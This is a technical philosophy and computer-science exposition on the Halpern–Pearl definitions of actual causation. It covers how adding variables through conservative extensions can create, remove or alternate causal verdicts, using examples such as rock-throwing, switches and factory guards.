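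Halpern and Pearl reach this verdict with a different witness, in which Suzy's rock hits at the earlier moment but the bottle does not shatter. They consider that scenario extremely unreasonable and propose to disallow it. Doing so would not rule out the witness above, in which no rock hits at all.

### Lee and Bareinboim's definition

In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) propose a definition that accepts Suzy's throw as a cause and rejects the switch. They first distinguish dependence, where the outcome would have been different without the cause, from production, where the cause brings about the outcome through a chain of intermediate events. Hall argued that these are two separate concepts of causation. Halpern and Pearl replied that their definition needs only one concept, because part (a) captures some of dependence and part (b) some of production. The switch poses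 a difficulty for that reply, because an actual-value witness passes part (b) automatically, so part (b) does not help exclude the switch.

Earlier attempts to add a test of production each got one of the two cases wrong. In 2018, Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens required that the alternative value of the cause not also produce the outcome. This rules out the switch as a cause, since its other position also lights the lamp, but it rules out Suzy's throw too, because her not throwing would have let Billy's rock hit instead. In 2021, Beckers relaxed the requirement to compare production along only one path, which makes both Suzy's throw and the switch count as causes again.

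Lee and Bareinboim allow a witness to give variables non-actual values, as the original definition does, but they restrict which variables it may contain. A variable is eligible only if it would keep its actual value when one changes the candidate cause and nothing else. Given an alternative value x′ for the candidate X = x, they then impose three conditions:

- Dependence: changing X to x′ and setting the witness variables removes the outcome, and no smaller set of these variables could remove it.
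- Production: some path leads from X to the outcome on which every intermediate variable changes its value and is itself a cause of the outcome under the same definition. A direct link from X to the outcome passes automatically.
- Asymmetry: in a model where X has the value x′ from the start, X = x′ does not satisfy the first two conditions for the same outcome.

In the lamp example, changing S changes both C₁ and C₂, so neither is eligible to be held fixed. With nothing held fixed, the lamp stays on when S changes. Its being on therefore does not depend on S, and S = 1 is not a cause.

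In the model with both throws and both hits, Billy would still throw if Suzy did not, so BT is eligible. Setting both BT and ST to 0 leaves the bottle whole, but setting only one of them to 0 does not. The path from ST to the shattering runs through SH, which changes from 1 to 0 and is itself a cause of the shattering. Asymmetry holds because no eligible witness leaves the bottle whole if Suzy throws. Her throw is therefore a cause. Billy's throw fails the production condition because its only path runs through BH, which is 0 both in the witness and in fact.

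The railway model with LI and RI needs the asymmetry condition. It has the same equation as an example Lee and Bareinboim call a multiplexer. Setting LI to 0 makes the arrival depend on the flip, so the first two conditions hold. But if the engineer had left the switch alone, setting RI to 0 would have made the arrival depend on leaving it alone in the same way. The two switch positions are symmetric, so neither is a cause.

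#### Do preemption and the switch have the same equation?

Lee and Bareinboim also claim that no definition can separate preemption from switching in a coarse model. They write coarse preemption as Y = X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X), where X is the preempting cause and B is the backup. When B = 1, this reduces to Y = X ∨ ¬X, which is the equation for the lamp without its circuits. A definition that rejects X as a cause in one story must then reject it in the other. They conclude that the modeller must distinguish the two by adding either intermediate variables that trace the path of production or an outcome variable that records how the outcome came about.

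The argument is sound if B is fixed at 1 from outside the model, but the reduction fails if B is an endogenous variable. X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X) always has the same value as X ∨ B, the equation for two sufficient causes. Lee and Bareinboim's own definition counts X as a cause under that equation, so adding only the backup changes their verdict from non-cause to cause.

Intermediate variables alone are not enough to make Suzy's throw a cause. If the model has SH and BH but Billy's throw is exogenous, both hit variables change when Suzy's throw does, so neither is eligible and her throw is not a cause. Under this definition, her throw becomes a cause when the model includes an endogenous backup that does not depend on it. The hit variables serve to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause.

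| Candidate | Added variables | Original | Updated | Modified | Lee and Bareinboim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, S = 1 | none | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| | C₁, C₂ | cause | cause | cause | not a cause |
| Railway, the flip | none | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| | LT, RT | cause | cause | cause | not a cause |
| | LI, RI | cause | cause | part of a joint cause | not a cause |
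| Suzy's throw, Billy's throw exogenous | none | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| | BT | cause | cause | part of a joint cause | cause |
| | SH, BH | cause | cause | cause | not a cause |
| | BT, SH, BH | cause | cause | cause | cause |

The restriction on witnesses has an unwelcome result in the window story, where Billy lets Suzy go first and would have thrown if she had not. There BT = ¬ST, so Billy's throw is not eligible, and Suzy's throw is not a cause of the broken window. Lee and Bareinboim accept that this kind of preemption is structurally a switch, but to remedy the result they borrow the legal doctrine that a voluntary intervening act breaks a causal chain. The modeller declares Billy's decision voluntary, cuts its dependence on Suzy and fixes it at its actual value of 0, so the window then depends on her throw. The modeller has to specify which variables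 are voluntary, because the equations do not contain that information.

#### A finer outcome

Lee and Bareinboim's other solution is to give the outcome variable more values. In their example, Alice and Bob each send a file to a server, and Alice's arrives first. If the server keeps the first file it receives, the outcome is "Alice's file", and only her request is a cause. If later files overwrite earlier ones, the outcome is "Bob's file", and only his request is a cause. If the server merges the files, both requests are causes. If the outcome variable records only whether some file appeared, all three policies give the same equation, and both requests count as causes again. Under the modified definition, however, they count only as parts of a joint cause.

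Halpern and Pearl considered the same device for the bottle, with BS = 1 if Suzy's rock shatters it and BS = 2 if Billy's does. Suzy's throw is then a but-for cause of BS = 1, and Billy's is not a cause. They say this "borders on cheating", because the modeller has to know whose rock shattered the bottle before assigning the value.

A further problem is that the finer variable changes the effect being explained. In the same three-valued model, the original and updated definitions still count both throws as causes of the bottle shattering one way or the other. The distinction matters in an example that Halpern and Pearl take from Jonathan Bennett, in which heavy rain in April prevents a forest fire in May, and lightning burns the forest in June. The rain is a cause of there being a fire in June, but not of there being a fire at all.

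A finer outcome also fails to separate preemption from switching. If the lamp's variable records which circuit lit it, S = 1 is a but-for cause of the lamp being lit by the first circuit, just as Suzy's throw is a but-for cause of the bottle being shattered by her rock. Lee and Bareinboim themselves observe that someone who asks "why did the bottle shatter?" is contrasting shattering with not shattering, and so groups together the different ways it might have shattered. The coarse outcome is the right one for that question.

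### A copy that makes almost anything a cause

The lamp is not a special case. It follows from the three Halpern–Pearl definitions alone that a single added variable can make almost any event a cause of almost any other. Take an acyclic model and a context in which A = 1 and B = 1, where A and B are different variables that could each have been 0, and A is not downstream of B. Add a variable N with the equation

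N = A

and leave the equation for B as it was, with one exception: B = 0 whenever A = 0 and N = 1.

The new model is still acyclic, because N comes directly after A, and A does not depend on B. It is also a conservative extension, because every intervention on the old variables has the same result as before. Unless someone intervenes on N, N equals A, so A = 0 and N = 1 never occur together and the exception never applies.

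Yet A = 1 is now a cause of B = 1. If we hold N at its actual value of 1 and set A to 0, the exception applies and B becomes 0. This is an actual-value witness for a single variable, so A = 1 is a cause under all three definitions, and no further conservative extension can reverse that verdict.

For most pairs of events, a model like this would be false. For example, let A be Billy's throw and B the shattering of the bottle, in the model with hit variables. The exception then implies that if Billy did not throw but N was still 1, the bottle would survive a direct hit from Suzy's rock. If N stands for something real, such as a witness's report that Billy threw, an experimenter can test this by arranging a false report, and the bottle will still shatter when Suzy's rock hits it.

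For some pairs the model is true. Suppose a laboratory's ventilation fan runs all day, whether the door is open or shut. A sensor reports whether the door is open, and to guard against faulty equipment, a controller stops the fan if the sensor reports an open door while the latch is closed. Let A = 1 if the door is open, N = 1 if the sensor reports it open, and B = 1 if the fan is running. These variables satisfy the equations exactly. An engineer can jam the sensor, so N also meets the requirement that any added variable be open to intervention. If the door is open, its being open is a cause of the fan's running under all three definitions, although the fan would also run with the door shut.

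The construction mirrors the one Halpern uses to remove unwanted causes that the original definition produces. Both change the equation for the outcome only for combinations of values that cannot occur unless someone intervenes on the new variable, so no experiment that leaves that variable alone can distinguish the old model from the new one. A modeller who wants to justify N therefore needs evidence about N itself.

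Lee and Bareinboim's definition blocks this construction, because N changes when A does and is therefore not eligible as a witness. A different sort of variable gets past their restriction. Halpern and Pearl describe Fred, who loses a finger in a factory machine. Surgeons sew it back on, and a month later it works perfectly. The accident is not a cause of the finger's working, since it would have worked anyway. Now add Larry, a loan shark who might have been waiting outside to cut off the same finger and throw it away, but who was not there. If Larry had been waiting, the accident would have kept Fred out of his reach by sending Fred to hospital. With FS for the accident, LL for Larry's lying in wait and FF for the working finger, the equation is

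FF = FS ∨ ¬LL

and in fact FS = 1 and LL = 0. If LL is 1, the finger works only if the accident happens, so under the original and updated definitions the accident is a cause. Under the modified definition it is part of a joint cause, together with Larry's absence. Larry's absence does not depend on the accident, so LL is eligible as a witness for Lee and Bareinboim as well, and the accident passes all three of their conditions.

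Halpern and Pearl leave the decision to the modeller. If Larry is purely fanciful, the modeller should disallow every setting in which he is waiting. If people in Fred's position commonly lose fingers for good, Halpern and Pearl find it more reasonable to call the accident a cause. The verdict therefore depends on how common a danger is, even when that danger never arose.

### Hall's replaced variable

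The examples so far add variables and keep the old ones, but Hall's "plainly silly" result came from replacing one. In the first model, B copies A and E copies D, with A = D = 1. The second model replaces A with X, which is 1 in contexts where A and D agree. B is then 1 exactly when X = D, so D = 1 becomes a cause of B = 1. Hall thought this was no less silly if causal claims are relative to a model.

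Halpern agrees, provided the first model describes the world correctly. In his polling story, the second model is the correct one, because nobody asks Betty and the clerk has to rely on David's report about Edward.

The two models also give different values for B in an experiment that sets D to 0. In the first model, B stays at 1 because it copies A. In the second, B becomes 0 because X is still 1 and so differs from D. Both models contain B and D, so the second is not a refinement of the first, and at most one of them can be true of a given case. If the correctness of equations is objective, as Halpern and Hitchcock hold, Hall's modeller has made a factual mistake. One can find it by changing David's report and checking whether the clerk's record of Betty changes too.

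A small change to the example corrects the mistake and keeps the verdict. The new starting model has only D, B and E, and the context directly supplies the value that B used to copy from A. In this model, D = 1 is not a cause of B = 1. The extended model adds X, which equals 1 if and only if D matches the value the context gives to B, and keeps the equation that makes B equal to 1 exactly when X = D. If someone sets D to 0, X becomes 0 too, and B is still 1. The model with X is now a conservative extension of the one without it. But holding X at 1 while setting D to 0 makes B = 0, so D = 1 is a cause of B = 1 under all three definitions.

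In this context X copies D, and B fails when X and D differ, as the fan fails when the sensor does not match the latch. But an engineer can jam the sensor because it is a separate device, whereas "Betty and Edward agree" is not separate from their two preferences. The only way to keep it true while changing Edward's preference is to change Betty's.

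## What a conservative extension preserves

If modellers could add variables without restriction, they could get almost any verdict they liked. Halpern shows this with the model of the two rocks that includes the hit variables SH and BH, in which Billy's throw is not a cause. He adds one more variable and changes the equation for the bottle:

BH₁ = BT

BS = SH ∨ BT ∨ BH₁

Billy's throw can now shatter the bottle without his rock hitting it. If we set ST to 0, the bottle shatters if and only if Billy throws, even if we reset BH to 0. His throw is therefore a cause under the original and updated definitions. Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw was a cause by itself but is now only part of a joint cause with Billy's, because holding BH at 0 no longer prevents his throw from shattering the bottle.

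Halpern says this "seems like cheating", because it gives Billy a new way of affecting the bottle. Suppose a bystander catches both rocks in mid-air, so that SH and BH are both 0. The bottle stays whole in the old model but shatters in the new one because Billy threw. The two models give different results for the same experiment on variables they share, so at most one is right. Halpern compares legitimate refinement to looking at the same scene through a better magnifying glass. The observer may discover hidden variables, but any setting of the old variables should still give the same observations.

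### The definition and how to check it

Let M be a causal model whose endogenous variables form the set V. A model M′ is a conservative extension of M if it meets three conditions:

- M′ has the same exogenous variables as M.
- Every variable in V is also endogenous in M′.
- For every context u, every variable X in V and every setting w of the set W of all the other variables in V, (M, u) ⊨ [W←w](X = x) if and only if (M′, u) ⊨ [W←w](X = x).

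The third condition requires X to have the same value in both models whenever every other old variable is fixed and the new variables follow their equations. This must hold in every context, including those in which Billy stays at home.

The first condition still allows a modeller to add a variable for something that used to be in the background. If an exogenous variable U determines whether Billy throws, and the bottle's equation is BS = ST ∨ U, the modeller can keep U, add BT = U and rewrite the bottle's equation as BS = ST ∨ BT. The new model allows interventions on Billy's throw, and its exogenous variables are unchanged.

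The old variables must also keep the same possible values, a requirement Halpern's wording leaves implicit. An example by Jonathan Livengood, which Halpern discusses for a different purpose, shows why this matters. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and the two votes for B are not causes of A's victory. If people can also vote for a third candidate, C, but nobody does, every election in which people vote only for A or B comes out as before. But we can now move eight of A's votes to C, leaving A with 9 votes, B with 2 and C with 8. If one of B's supporters also voted for C, A and C would tie. Under the original and updated definitions, that supporter's vote for B is therefore a cause of A's victory, although the modeller has added no variable.

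The table shows the check of the outcome's equation for three extensions: the two circuits added to the lamp and its switch, the hit variables added to the three-variable rock model, and BH₁ added to the model with hit variables.

| Old variables fixed | Outcome in old model | Added variables | Outcome in new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | Y = 1 | C₁ = 0, C₂ = 1 | Y = 1 |
| S = 1 | Y = 1 | C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0 | Y = 1 |
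| ST = 0, BT = 0 | BS = 0 | SH = 0, BH = 0 | BS = 0 |
| ST = 0, BT = 1 | BS = 1 | SH = 0, BH = 1 | BS = 1 |
| ST = 1, BT = 0 | BS = 1 | SH = 1, BH = 0 | BS = 1 |
| ST = 1, BT = 1 | BS = 1 | SH = 1, BH = 0 | BS = 1 |
| ST = 0, BT = 1, SH = 0, BH = 0 | BS = 0 | BH₁ = 1 | BS = 1 |

The circuits and the hit variables pass. The context alone determines S, ST and BT in both the old and new models, so they need no rows of their own. BH₁ fails in the last row, and a single failed row makes the extension non-conservative. BH₁ would pass if we compared the same large model with the three-variable one, since BS equals ST ∨ BT in both. Whether an extension is conservative therefore depends on what the old model contains. BH₁ is consistent with everything known to someone who has only seen the throws and the broken glass, but not with what is known to someone who can also intervene on the hits.

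The third column also shows where the modeller has freedom. C₁ and C₂ are never both 0 in the old model of the lamp, so that model implies nothing about this combination, and the modeller can choose an equation that makes the lamp off in that case. The witness that makes the switch a cause uses this combination. In the rock-throwing model, the combination ST = 0, BT = 1, SH = 0 and BH = 0 occurs only if someone intervenes on a hit variable. Together with BS = 0, this combination describes the world that makes Suzy's throw a cause when we hold BH fixed, which is also the world in which part (b) fails for Billy's throw.

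### Agreement on all the old formulas

The definition compares the models only under interventions that fix all the old variables but one. Claims of causation usually involve interventions on one or two variables, with the others left to follow their equations. Halpern proves a lemma that covers these interventions too. It applies to causal formulas, which are statements of the form [Y←y]φ, where Y may be empty, and any combinations of such statements with "and", "or" and "not". If M′ is a conservative extension of M, then every causal formula that mentions only old variables has the same truth value in both models in every context.

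His proof takes the old variables in causal order, X₁, …, Xₙ, so that each depends only on earlier ones. Consider any intervention on some of them, and suppose X₁, …, Xⱼ₋₁ have the same values in both models. If the intervention fixes Xⱼ, the models agree on it. If not, we also fix every other old variable that the intervention left free. Fixing the earlier ones at the values they already have changes nothing, and we can fix the later ones at any values because Xⱼ does not depend on them. All the old variables except Xⱼ are now fixed, so by the definition Xⱼ has the same value in both models. The induction can start at X₁, which has no earlier variables. The models therefore agree on the value of every old variable, and so on every combination of those values.

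For example, suppose Billy lets Suzy throw first at a window. The original equations are BT = ¬ST and WB = ST ∨ BT. The extension adds the flight of Suzy's rock, with SF = ST and WB = SF ∨ BT. If we set ST to 0 without fixing BT, BT becomes 1 in both models, so also fixing BT at 1 changes nothing. With ST and BT both fixed, WB must have the same value in both models by the definition of a conservative extension.

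The lemma saves a lot of checking. A model with five two-valued variables has 243 possible interventions, since one can leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. The definition requires only 80 comparisons in each context, one for each of the five variables under each of the 16 settings of the other four. The lemma also makes it possible to extend a model in stages. If M′ is a conservative extension of M, and M″ is a conservative extension of M′, then M″ is a conservative extension of M, because an intervention on the variables of M is also an intervention on some of the variables of M′.

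### But-for dependence

The but-for test for X = x uses only the formulas X = x, φ and [X←x′]¬φ. When X and φ involve only old variables, the lemma covers all three formulas, so a conservative extension cannot create or remove but-for dependence between old variables. For example, adding any number of circuits and relays between the switch and the lamp will not make the light but-for dependent on the switch. But-for causes count as causes under all three definitions, so a but-for cause in the old model is still a cause under all three in the new one.

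The result is useful even to people who reject the Halpern–Pearl definitions. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) regards this kind of dependence as arguably sufficient for actual causation, though not necessary. Beckers also proves that if Y depends on X, possibly while an experimenter holds other variables fixed, then X is an ancestor of Y in the causal graph, meaning that a chain of arrows leads from X to Y. By the lemma, added variables therefore cannot remove an ancestor that such an experiment has revealed, but they can add new ones. For example, the switch is an ancestor of the lamp only in the model with circuits.

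Beckers makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw with a non-conservative change, which keeps the same variables but deletes the arrow from BH to BS. If Suzy's rock does not hit, the bottle may then either shatter or stay whole. Beckers calls one model an interventional extension of another if it still allows everything that could happen under an intervention in the other. The altered model is an extension in this sense, but it also allows outcomes that the original did not. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have stayed whole, and on Beckers's definition this makes her throw a cause. A conservative extension does not change the relations among the old variables, so one must instead find a new variable to hold fixed.

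### Causes that added variables cannot remove

The lemma implies that conservative extensions preserve more than but-for causes. Suppose that X = x is a single-variable cause of φ in (M, u) with an actual-value witness, in which the variables W are held at their actual values w\* and X is set to x′. Then X = x is a cause of φ in every conservative extension M′ of M, under all three definitions. We prove this by checking each condition in M′.

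- AC1 holds because "X = x and φ" is a formula over old variables.
- Part (a) of AC2 holds because W = w\* and [X←x′, W←w\*]¬φ are also formulas over old variables. The old witness is therefore still an actual-value witness in M′.
- Part (b) holds in both its versions. Put X back to x, hold any of the variables in W at w\*, and reset any others, including new ones, to their actual values. Each of these variables had that value already, so nothing changes and φ is true.
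- AC3 holds because a single variable has no smaller part that could be a cause instead.

The modified definition allows only actual-value witnesses, so every single-variable cause has one. Conservative extensions can therefore add single-variable causes under that definition but never remove them. This is why, once the construction with N = A makes A = 1 a cause, further conservative extensions cannot change that. The same is true of Suzy's throw once the model contains BH, and of the engineer's flip of the railway switch once the model contains a variable for whether the train took the left track.

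The result partly answers Hitchcock's question about when verdicts survive the addition or deletion of variables. If a coarse model's equations are correct, adding detail will not overturn a finding that a single variable is a cause under the modified definition. A finding of no cause, however, may change. If the larger model is a conservative extension of the smaller one, deleting the extra variables may lose a single-variable cause but cannot create one.

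It also limits what a modeller can do about unwanted verdicts. Adding variables stopped Billy's throw and the unused power source in Spohn's circuit from counting as causes, but it cannot help with an example by Hitchcock that Halpern discusses. Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make Bodyguard look good, and Victim survives. If we hold the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, Victim dies. The antidote is therefore a cause of Victim's survival under all three definitions. Halpern reports that this is counterintuitive, since the antidote only neutralized a danger it had created. Adding variables for the chemistry or Assassin's motives cannot change the verdict if the extension is conservative, so Halpern appeals to normality instead.

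#### Joint causes

A conservative extension guarantees less for joint causes under the modified definition. By the same argument, the witness survives, so the variables in the joint cause still satisfy AC1 and AC2 together. But a proper subset of them may now satisfy both conditions too, in which case the joint cause fails AC3. At least one of the variables must therefore remain a cause or part of a cause, though the lemma does not determine which.

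In the forest fire where lightning (L) and a match (MD) would each have been enough, the answer depends entirely on what the modeller adds. Let A = L ∧ ¬MD, B = ¬L ∧ MD and C = L ∧ MD, for the lightning alone, the match alone and the two together. The modified definition then gives these verdicts:

| Added variables | Equation for the fire | Lightning | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | L ∨ MD | part of a joint cause | part of a joint cause |
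| B | L ∨ B | cause | not a cause |
| A | MD ∨ A | not a cause | cause |
| A, B, C | A ∨ B ∨ C | cause | cause |

In the last model, A and B are actually 0 and C is 1. If we hold A and B at 0 and take away the lightning, C becomes 0 and there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself. The same argument applies to the match. Halpern approves of this result. He argues that the mechanism matters if the modeller has included variables for it, and that both the lightning and the match contributed to C, the mechanism that operated.

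The model with A, B and C is a conservative extension of each of the other three. Suppose an arsonist's lawyer adds B, so that the match is no longer a cause. The prosecutor can reply by adding A and C, which makes the match a cause by itself, and the lawyer can't undo that with any further conservative extension. Under the modified definition, when both sides may only add variables, the side that wants an event included among the causes therefore has the advantage. If the court rejects B because "the match alone" is not an event separate from the lightning and the match, it should reject A and C for the same reason.

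### Why other verdicts can change

The truth value of "Billy's throw is a cause of the shattering" changes when we add SH and BH, even though the sentence mentions only old variables. This is consistent with the lemma because "is a cause of" abbreviates a much longer statement, which refers to every endogenous variable in the model.

In a finite model, we can write out in full the claim that X = x is a single-variable cause under the modified definition. It is a chain of alternatives joined by "or", one for each set W that we might hold fixed and each alternative value of X. By the lemma, this formula has the same truth value in every conservative extension. But in the larger model it no longer expresses the whole claim of causation, because there are more sets we might hold fixed. In the three-variable model of the rocks, there are 4 candidates for W when we test one throw. With SH and BH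 there are 16, including the original 4. Adding alternatives can make the claim true but cannot make it false, so a conservative extension can add single-variable causes under the modified definition but not remove them.

Under the original and updated definitions, adding variables also makes it harder for each witness to satisfy part (b), which then covers resets of the new variables too. For this reason, Billy's throw stopped being a cause when BH was added to the model. His witness sets ST to 0 although Suzy threw, so BH differs from its actual value, and resetting BH to that value changes the outcome. This problem does not arise for witnesses that hold variables at their actual values.

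A single-variable cause can therefore stop being a cause under the two older definitions only if all its witnesses use non-actual values, and a non-cause can become a cause under any of the three definitions. Halpern combines these two possibilities to make the updated definition's verdict on one pair of events alternate indefinitely between cause and non-cause as variables are added. Every witness in such a sequence must use a non-actual value, because a witness with only actual values would keep the event a cause in every later extension.

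## Verdicts that alternate without end

Halpern proves in Theorem 6.1 that a verdict can alternate between cause and non-cause without end as variables are added to a model. He starts from a model in which two variables, A and B, have no influence on each other. He then builds an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the one before, in which the claim that A = 1 is a cause of B = 1 is false, then true, then false, and so on. The theorem applies to the updated definition. Halpern thanks Thomas Blanchard for finding a serious problem in an earlier version of the theorem.

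### Guards and indicators

A factory machine can illustrate the construction. Let A = 1 if a technician is on duty and B = 1 if the machine is running. The first model, M₀, has only these two variables. The context determines A, and B is 1 in every context.

M₁ adds X₁, which is 1 if the guard over the blades is closed. The guard is closed in every context, so X₁ is 0 only if someone intervenes. A cut-out stops the machine if the guard is open while no technician is on duty. B is therefore 0 if A = 0 and X₁ = 0, and 1 otherwise.

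M₂ adds Y₁, an indicator that shows whether the guard is closed, with Y₁ = X₁. The cut-out now acts only if the guard is open and the indicator shows it as open. A technician on duty also stops the machine if the guard and the indicator disagree. B is therefore 0 in two cases:

- A = 0 and X₁ = Y₁ = 0
- A = 1 and X₁ ≠ Y₁

M₃ adds a second guard, X₂, in the same way as the first. It is closed in every context, and B is now also 0 if A = 0 and X₂ = 0.

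In the actual context, a technician is on duty, the guards are closed, and the indicator shows the first guard as closed. Every variable is 1.

Each model is a conservative extension of the one before. In M₁ the guard stays closed unless someone opens it, so the machine runs with or without a technician, as in M₀. In M₃ the second guard likewise stays closed, and B follows the same rule as in M₂. For the step from M₁ to M₂, we can list the values of B in M₂:

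| X₁ (guard) | Y₁ (indicator) | B if A = 1 | B if A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the first two rows can occur while the indicator follows the guard, and they match M₁ exactly. The last two rows require an intervention on Y₁, and M₁ implies nothing about such an intervention.

Now we can test whether A = 1 is a cause of B = 1 under the updated definition.

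In M₀ the machine runs whatever A is, and there is no other variable to hold fixed. A = 1 is not a cause.

In M₁ we hold X₁ at 0. With the guard open, the machine stops if the technician is absent, so part (a) of AC2 holds. If the technician is present, the machine runs whether the guard stays open or closes again, so part (b) also holds, and A = 1 is a cause. Part (a) holds because the new variable allows a situation in which the technician's presence affects whether the machine runs.

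In M₂ part (a) still requires an open guard and an indicator that shows it as open, since no other row gives B = 0 when A = 0. X₁ must therefore be in W, held at 0. The indicator can be in either set, and part (b) fails both ways:

- If Y₁ is in Z, part (b) lets us reset it to its actual value of 1 while the guard stays open. The guard and indicator then disagree, and the technician stops the machine.
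- If Y₁ is in W, held at 0, part (b) lets us keep Y₁ at 0 and release X₁, so the guard closes. They disagree again, and the machine stops.

A = 1 is not a cause in M₂. Y₁ left part (a) intact and broke part (b).

In M₃ we hold X₂ at 0 and leave the first guard and its indicator alone. The machine then runs if the technician is present and stops if not. Resetting any of the other variables to 1 changes nothing, so A = 1 is a cause again.

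M₄ gives the second guard its own indicator, M₅ adds a third guard, and so on. When every guard has an indicator, part (a) requires some guard to be open and its indicator to agree, but part (b) fails for that pair as it did in M₂. When the latest guard has no indicator, opening that guard gives a witness.

The step that adds a guard works in any acyclic model where A = 1 and B = 1, both variables can be 0, and A is not downstream of B. It adds a variable X that is 1 unless someone intervenes, and makes one exception to B's equation, setting B to 0 whenever A and X are both 0. Then A = 1 is a cause of B = 1 under the original and updated definitions. Part (b) is satisfied because the exception cannot apply when A is restored to 1.

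### The same models under the other definitions

Under the original definition, A = 1 remains a cause in M₂ and in every later model of the sequence, despite Halpern's indicators. In M₂ we put both X₁ and Y₁ in W and hold them at 0. The machine then stops if the technician is absent and runs if the technician is present. The original part (b) keeps all of W at the chosen values, so it excludes the case where the guard is closed while the indicator still shows it as open.

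Under the modified definition, A = 1 is not a cause by itself in any of the models, because the guards are actually closed, and while they are closed the machine runs without a technician. Whether A = 1 is part of a cause still alternates. In M₁ the machine stops if we both remove the technician and open the guard, but not if we do only one, so the technician's presence and the closed guard are a joint cause.

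In M₂ the closed guard, X₁ = 1, is a cause by itself. If we hold the indicator at its actual value of 1 and open the guard, the two no longer match and the technician on duty stops the machine. AC3 therefore excludes X₁ = 1 from any joint cause, along with the indicator's value, which is a but-for cause. Since the technician's absence matters only if the guard is open, A = 1 is no longer part of any cause. In M₃, A = 1 belongs to a new joint cause, together with the second closed guard.

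| Model | Variable added | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | none | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| M₁ | X₁, first guard | cause | cause | part of a joint cause |
| M₂ | Y₁, its indicator | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| M₃ | X₂, second guard | cause | cause | part of a joint cause |

The verdicts on the guard and the indicator do not alternate. From M₂ onwards, X₁ = 1 and Y₁ = 1 are single-variable causes with actual-value witnesses, so they remain causes in every conservative extension.

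### A variable that destroys a witness

To make the verdict alternate under the original definition too, we need a better variable than the indicator, and the proof of Halpern's Theorem 4.4 supplies one. The theorem shows that whenever the original definition accepts a single-variable cause that the updated one rejects, a modeller can add variables so that the original definition rejects it too. This interested Halpern partly because testing for causes seems easier under the original definition.

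The proof starts with one witness, which changes X to x′ and holds the variables W at the values w. Halpern adds a variable N that is 1 if X = x and W = w, and 0 otherwise. He then alters the equation for Y in two cases, both of which also require the remaining old variables to have the values that the settings of X and W would give them:

- If X = x and W = w but N = 0, Y takes the value it had in part (a), so the outcome does not occur.
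- If X = x′ and W = w but N = 1, Y = y, so the outcome does occur.

Neither case can arise unless someone intervenes on N, so the extension is conservative.

The witness fails in the larger model however we treat N. If we leave N free, part (b) lets us reset it to its actual value, 0, and by the first exception the outcome does not return. Holding N at 0 from the start has the same result. If we hold N at 1, the second exception applies, so the outcome does not disappear in part (a).

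For M₁ this recipe gives something quite ordinary. The witness opens the guard, so N is 1 if a technician is on duty and the guard is open. We can read N as an override that the technician engages to keep the machine running with its guard open. The equation for B becomes

B = X₁ ∨ N

The machine runs if the guard is closed or the override is engaged. In the actual situation, the guard is closed and the override is off. The technician can affect the machine only through the override, so A = 1 is not a cause under either of the older definitions, nor part of one under the modified definition. Without a variable for the override, the equation B = A ∨ X₁ is the same as the one for two rocks thrown at a bottle, with the technician in Billy's place and the guard in Suzy's. Halpern's N corresponds to BH, the variable for Billy's rock hitting the intact bottle.

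If we now replace every indicator in the sequence with an override, the verdict alternates under all three definitions. Let N₁ be the first override. Adding the second guard gives

B = (X₁ ∨ N₁) ∧ (X₂ ∨ A)

and adding its override, N₂ = A ∧ ¬X₂, gives

B = (X₁ ∨ N₁) ∧ (X₂ ∨ N₂)

With the first equation, A = 1 is a cause under the original and updated definitions, because we can open the second guard. Under the modified definition, it is part of a joint cause with X₂ = 1. With the second equation, it is neither a cause nor part of one. To stop the machine in part (a), some guard must be open with its override off. Putting the technician back can restart the machine only by engaging that override, which stays off in part (b). Halpern states his theorem only for the updated definition, but the phenomenon is not limited to that definition.

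### Permanent and destructible causes

Theorem 4.4 assumes that X = x is not a cause under the updated definition, but its proof uses this only to show that the witness holds some variable at a non-actual value. The proof needs such a variable because N must actually be 0. If the witness held every variable at its actual value, N would actually be 1, and resetting it to 1 would restore the outcome. The device therefore works against any witness with a non-actual value, whether or not X = x is a cause under the updated definition. It also works under the updated definition, because the updated part (b) includes everything the original requires.

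Halpern eliminates the witnesses one at a time by adding variables. He shows that each added variable N creates no new witnesses, because any witness in the larger model is still a witness when we drop N. In the worst case, he writes, one might need to add a variable for each choice of W and w. The standard examples have only one or two witnesses, but he could not prove a useful limit on how many there can be.

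A small change to the device avoids the counting, because a single variable can destroy all the witnesses at once. This leads to a division that Halpern does not state:

A single-variable cause of Y = y under the original or updated definition remains a cause under that definition in every conservative extension if and only if it is also a cause under the modified definition.

One direction we already have. A single-variable cause under the modified definition has an actual-value witness, and conservative extensions preserve those. For the other direction, suppose X = x is a cause of Y = y under one of the older definitions but is not by itself a cause under the modified one. Let P be all the variables other than X that come before Y in the causal order, and let p\* be their actual values. Add a variable N that is 1 if X = x and P ≠ p\*, and 0 otherwise. So N is 1 when the candidate cause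 is present but something else before Y has departed from what actually happened. Keep the equation for Y, with two exceptions:

- If X = x and P ≠ p\* but N = 0, Y takes some value other than y.
- If X ≠ x but N = 1, Y = y.

The actual value of N is 0, since P equals p\*. The exceptions never apply while N follows its own equation, so the extension is conservative. It is also acyclic, because N depends only on variables that come before Y.

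Now suppose that X = x had a witness in the larger model. We can follow it through AC2:

1. In part (a), X differs from x and Y differs from y. By the second exception, N is not 1. Either the witness holds N at 0 or it leaves N free.
2. In part (b), we restore X to x and keep the whole of W at w. N is 0 again, because the witness holds it there or because we reset it. Part (b) requires Y = y, so the first exception must not apply. Hence P = p\*.
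3. Every variable in W that comes before Y therefore has its actual value. Any variables in W that come after Y cannot affect it, and we can drop them.
4. What remains is an actual-value witness. In part (a) neither exception applied, so the old model gives the same result, and X = x was a cause there under the modified definition after all.

This contradicts the assumption, so there is no witness, and X = x is not a cause in the larger model. The argument applies to both the original and updated definitions.

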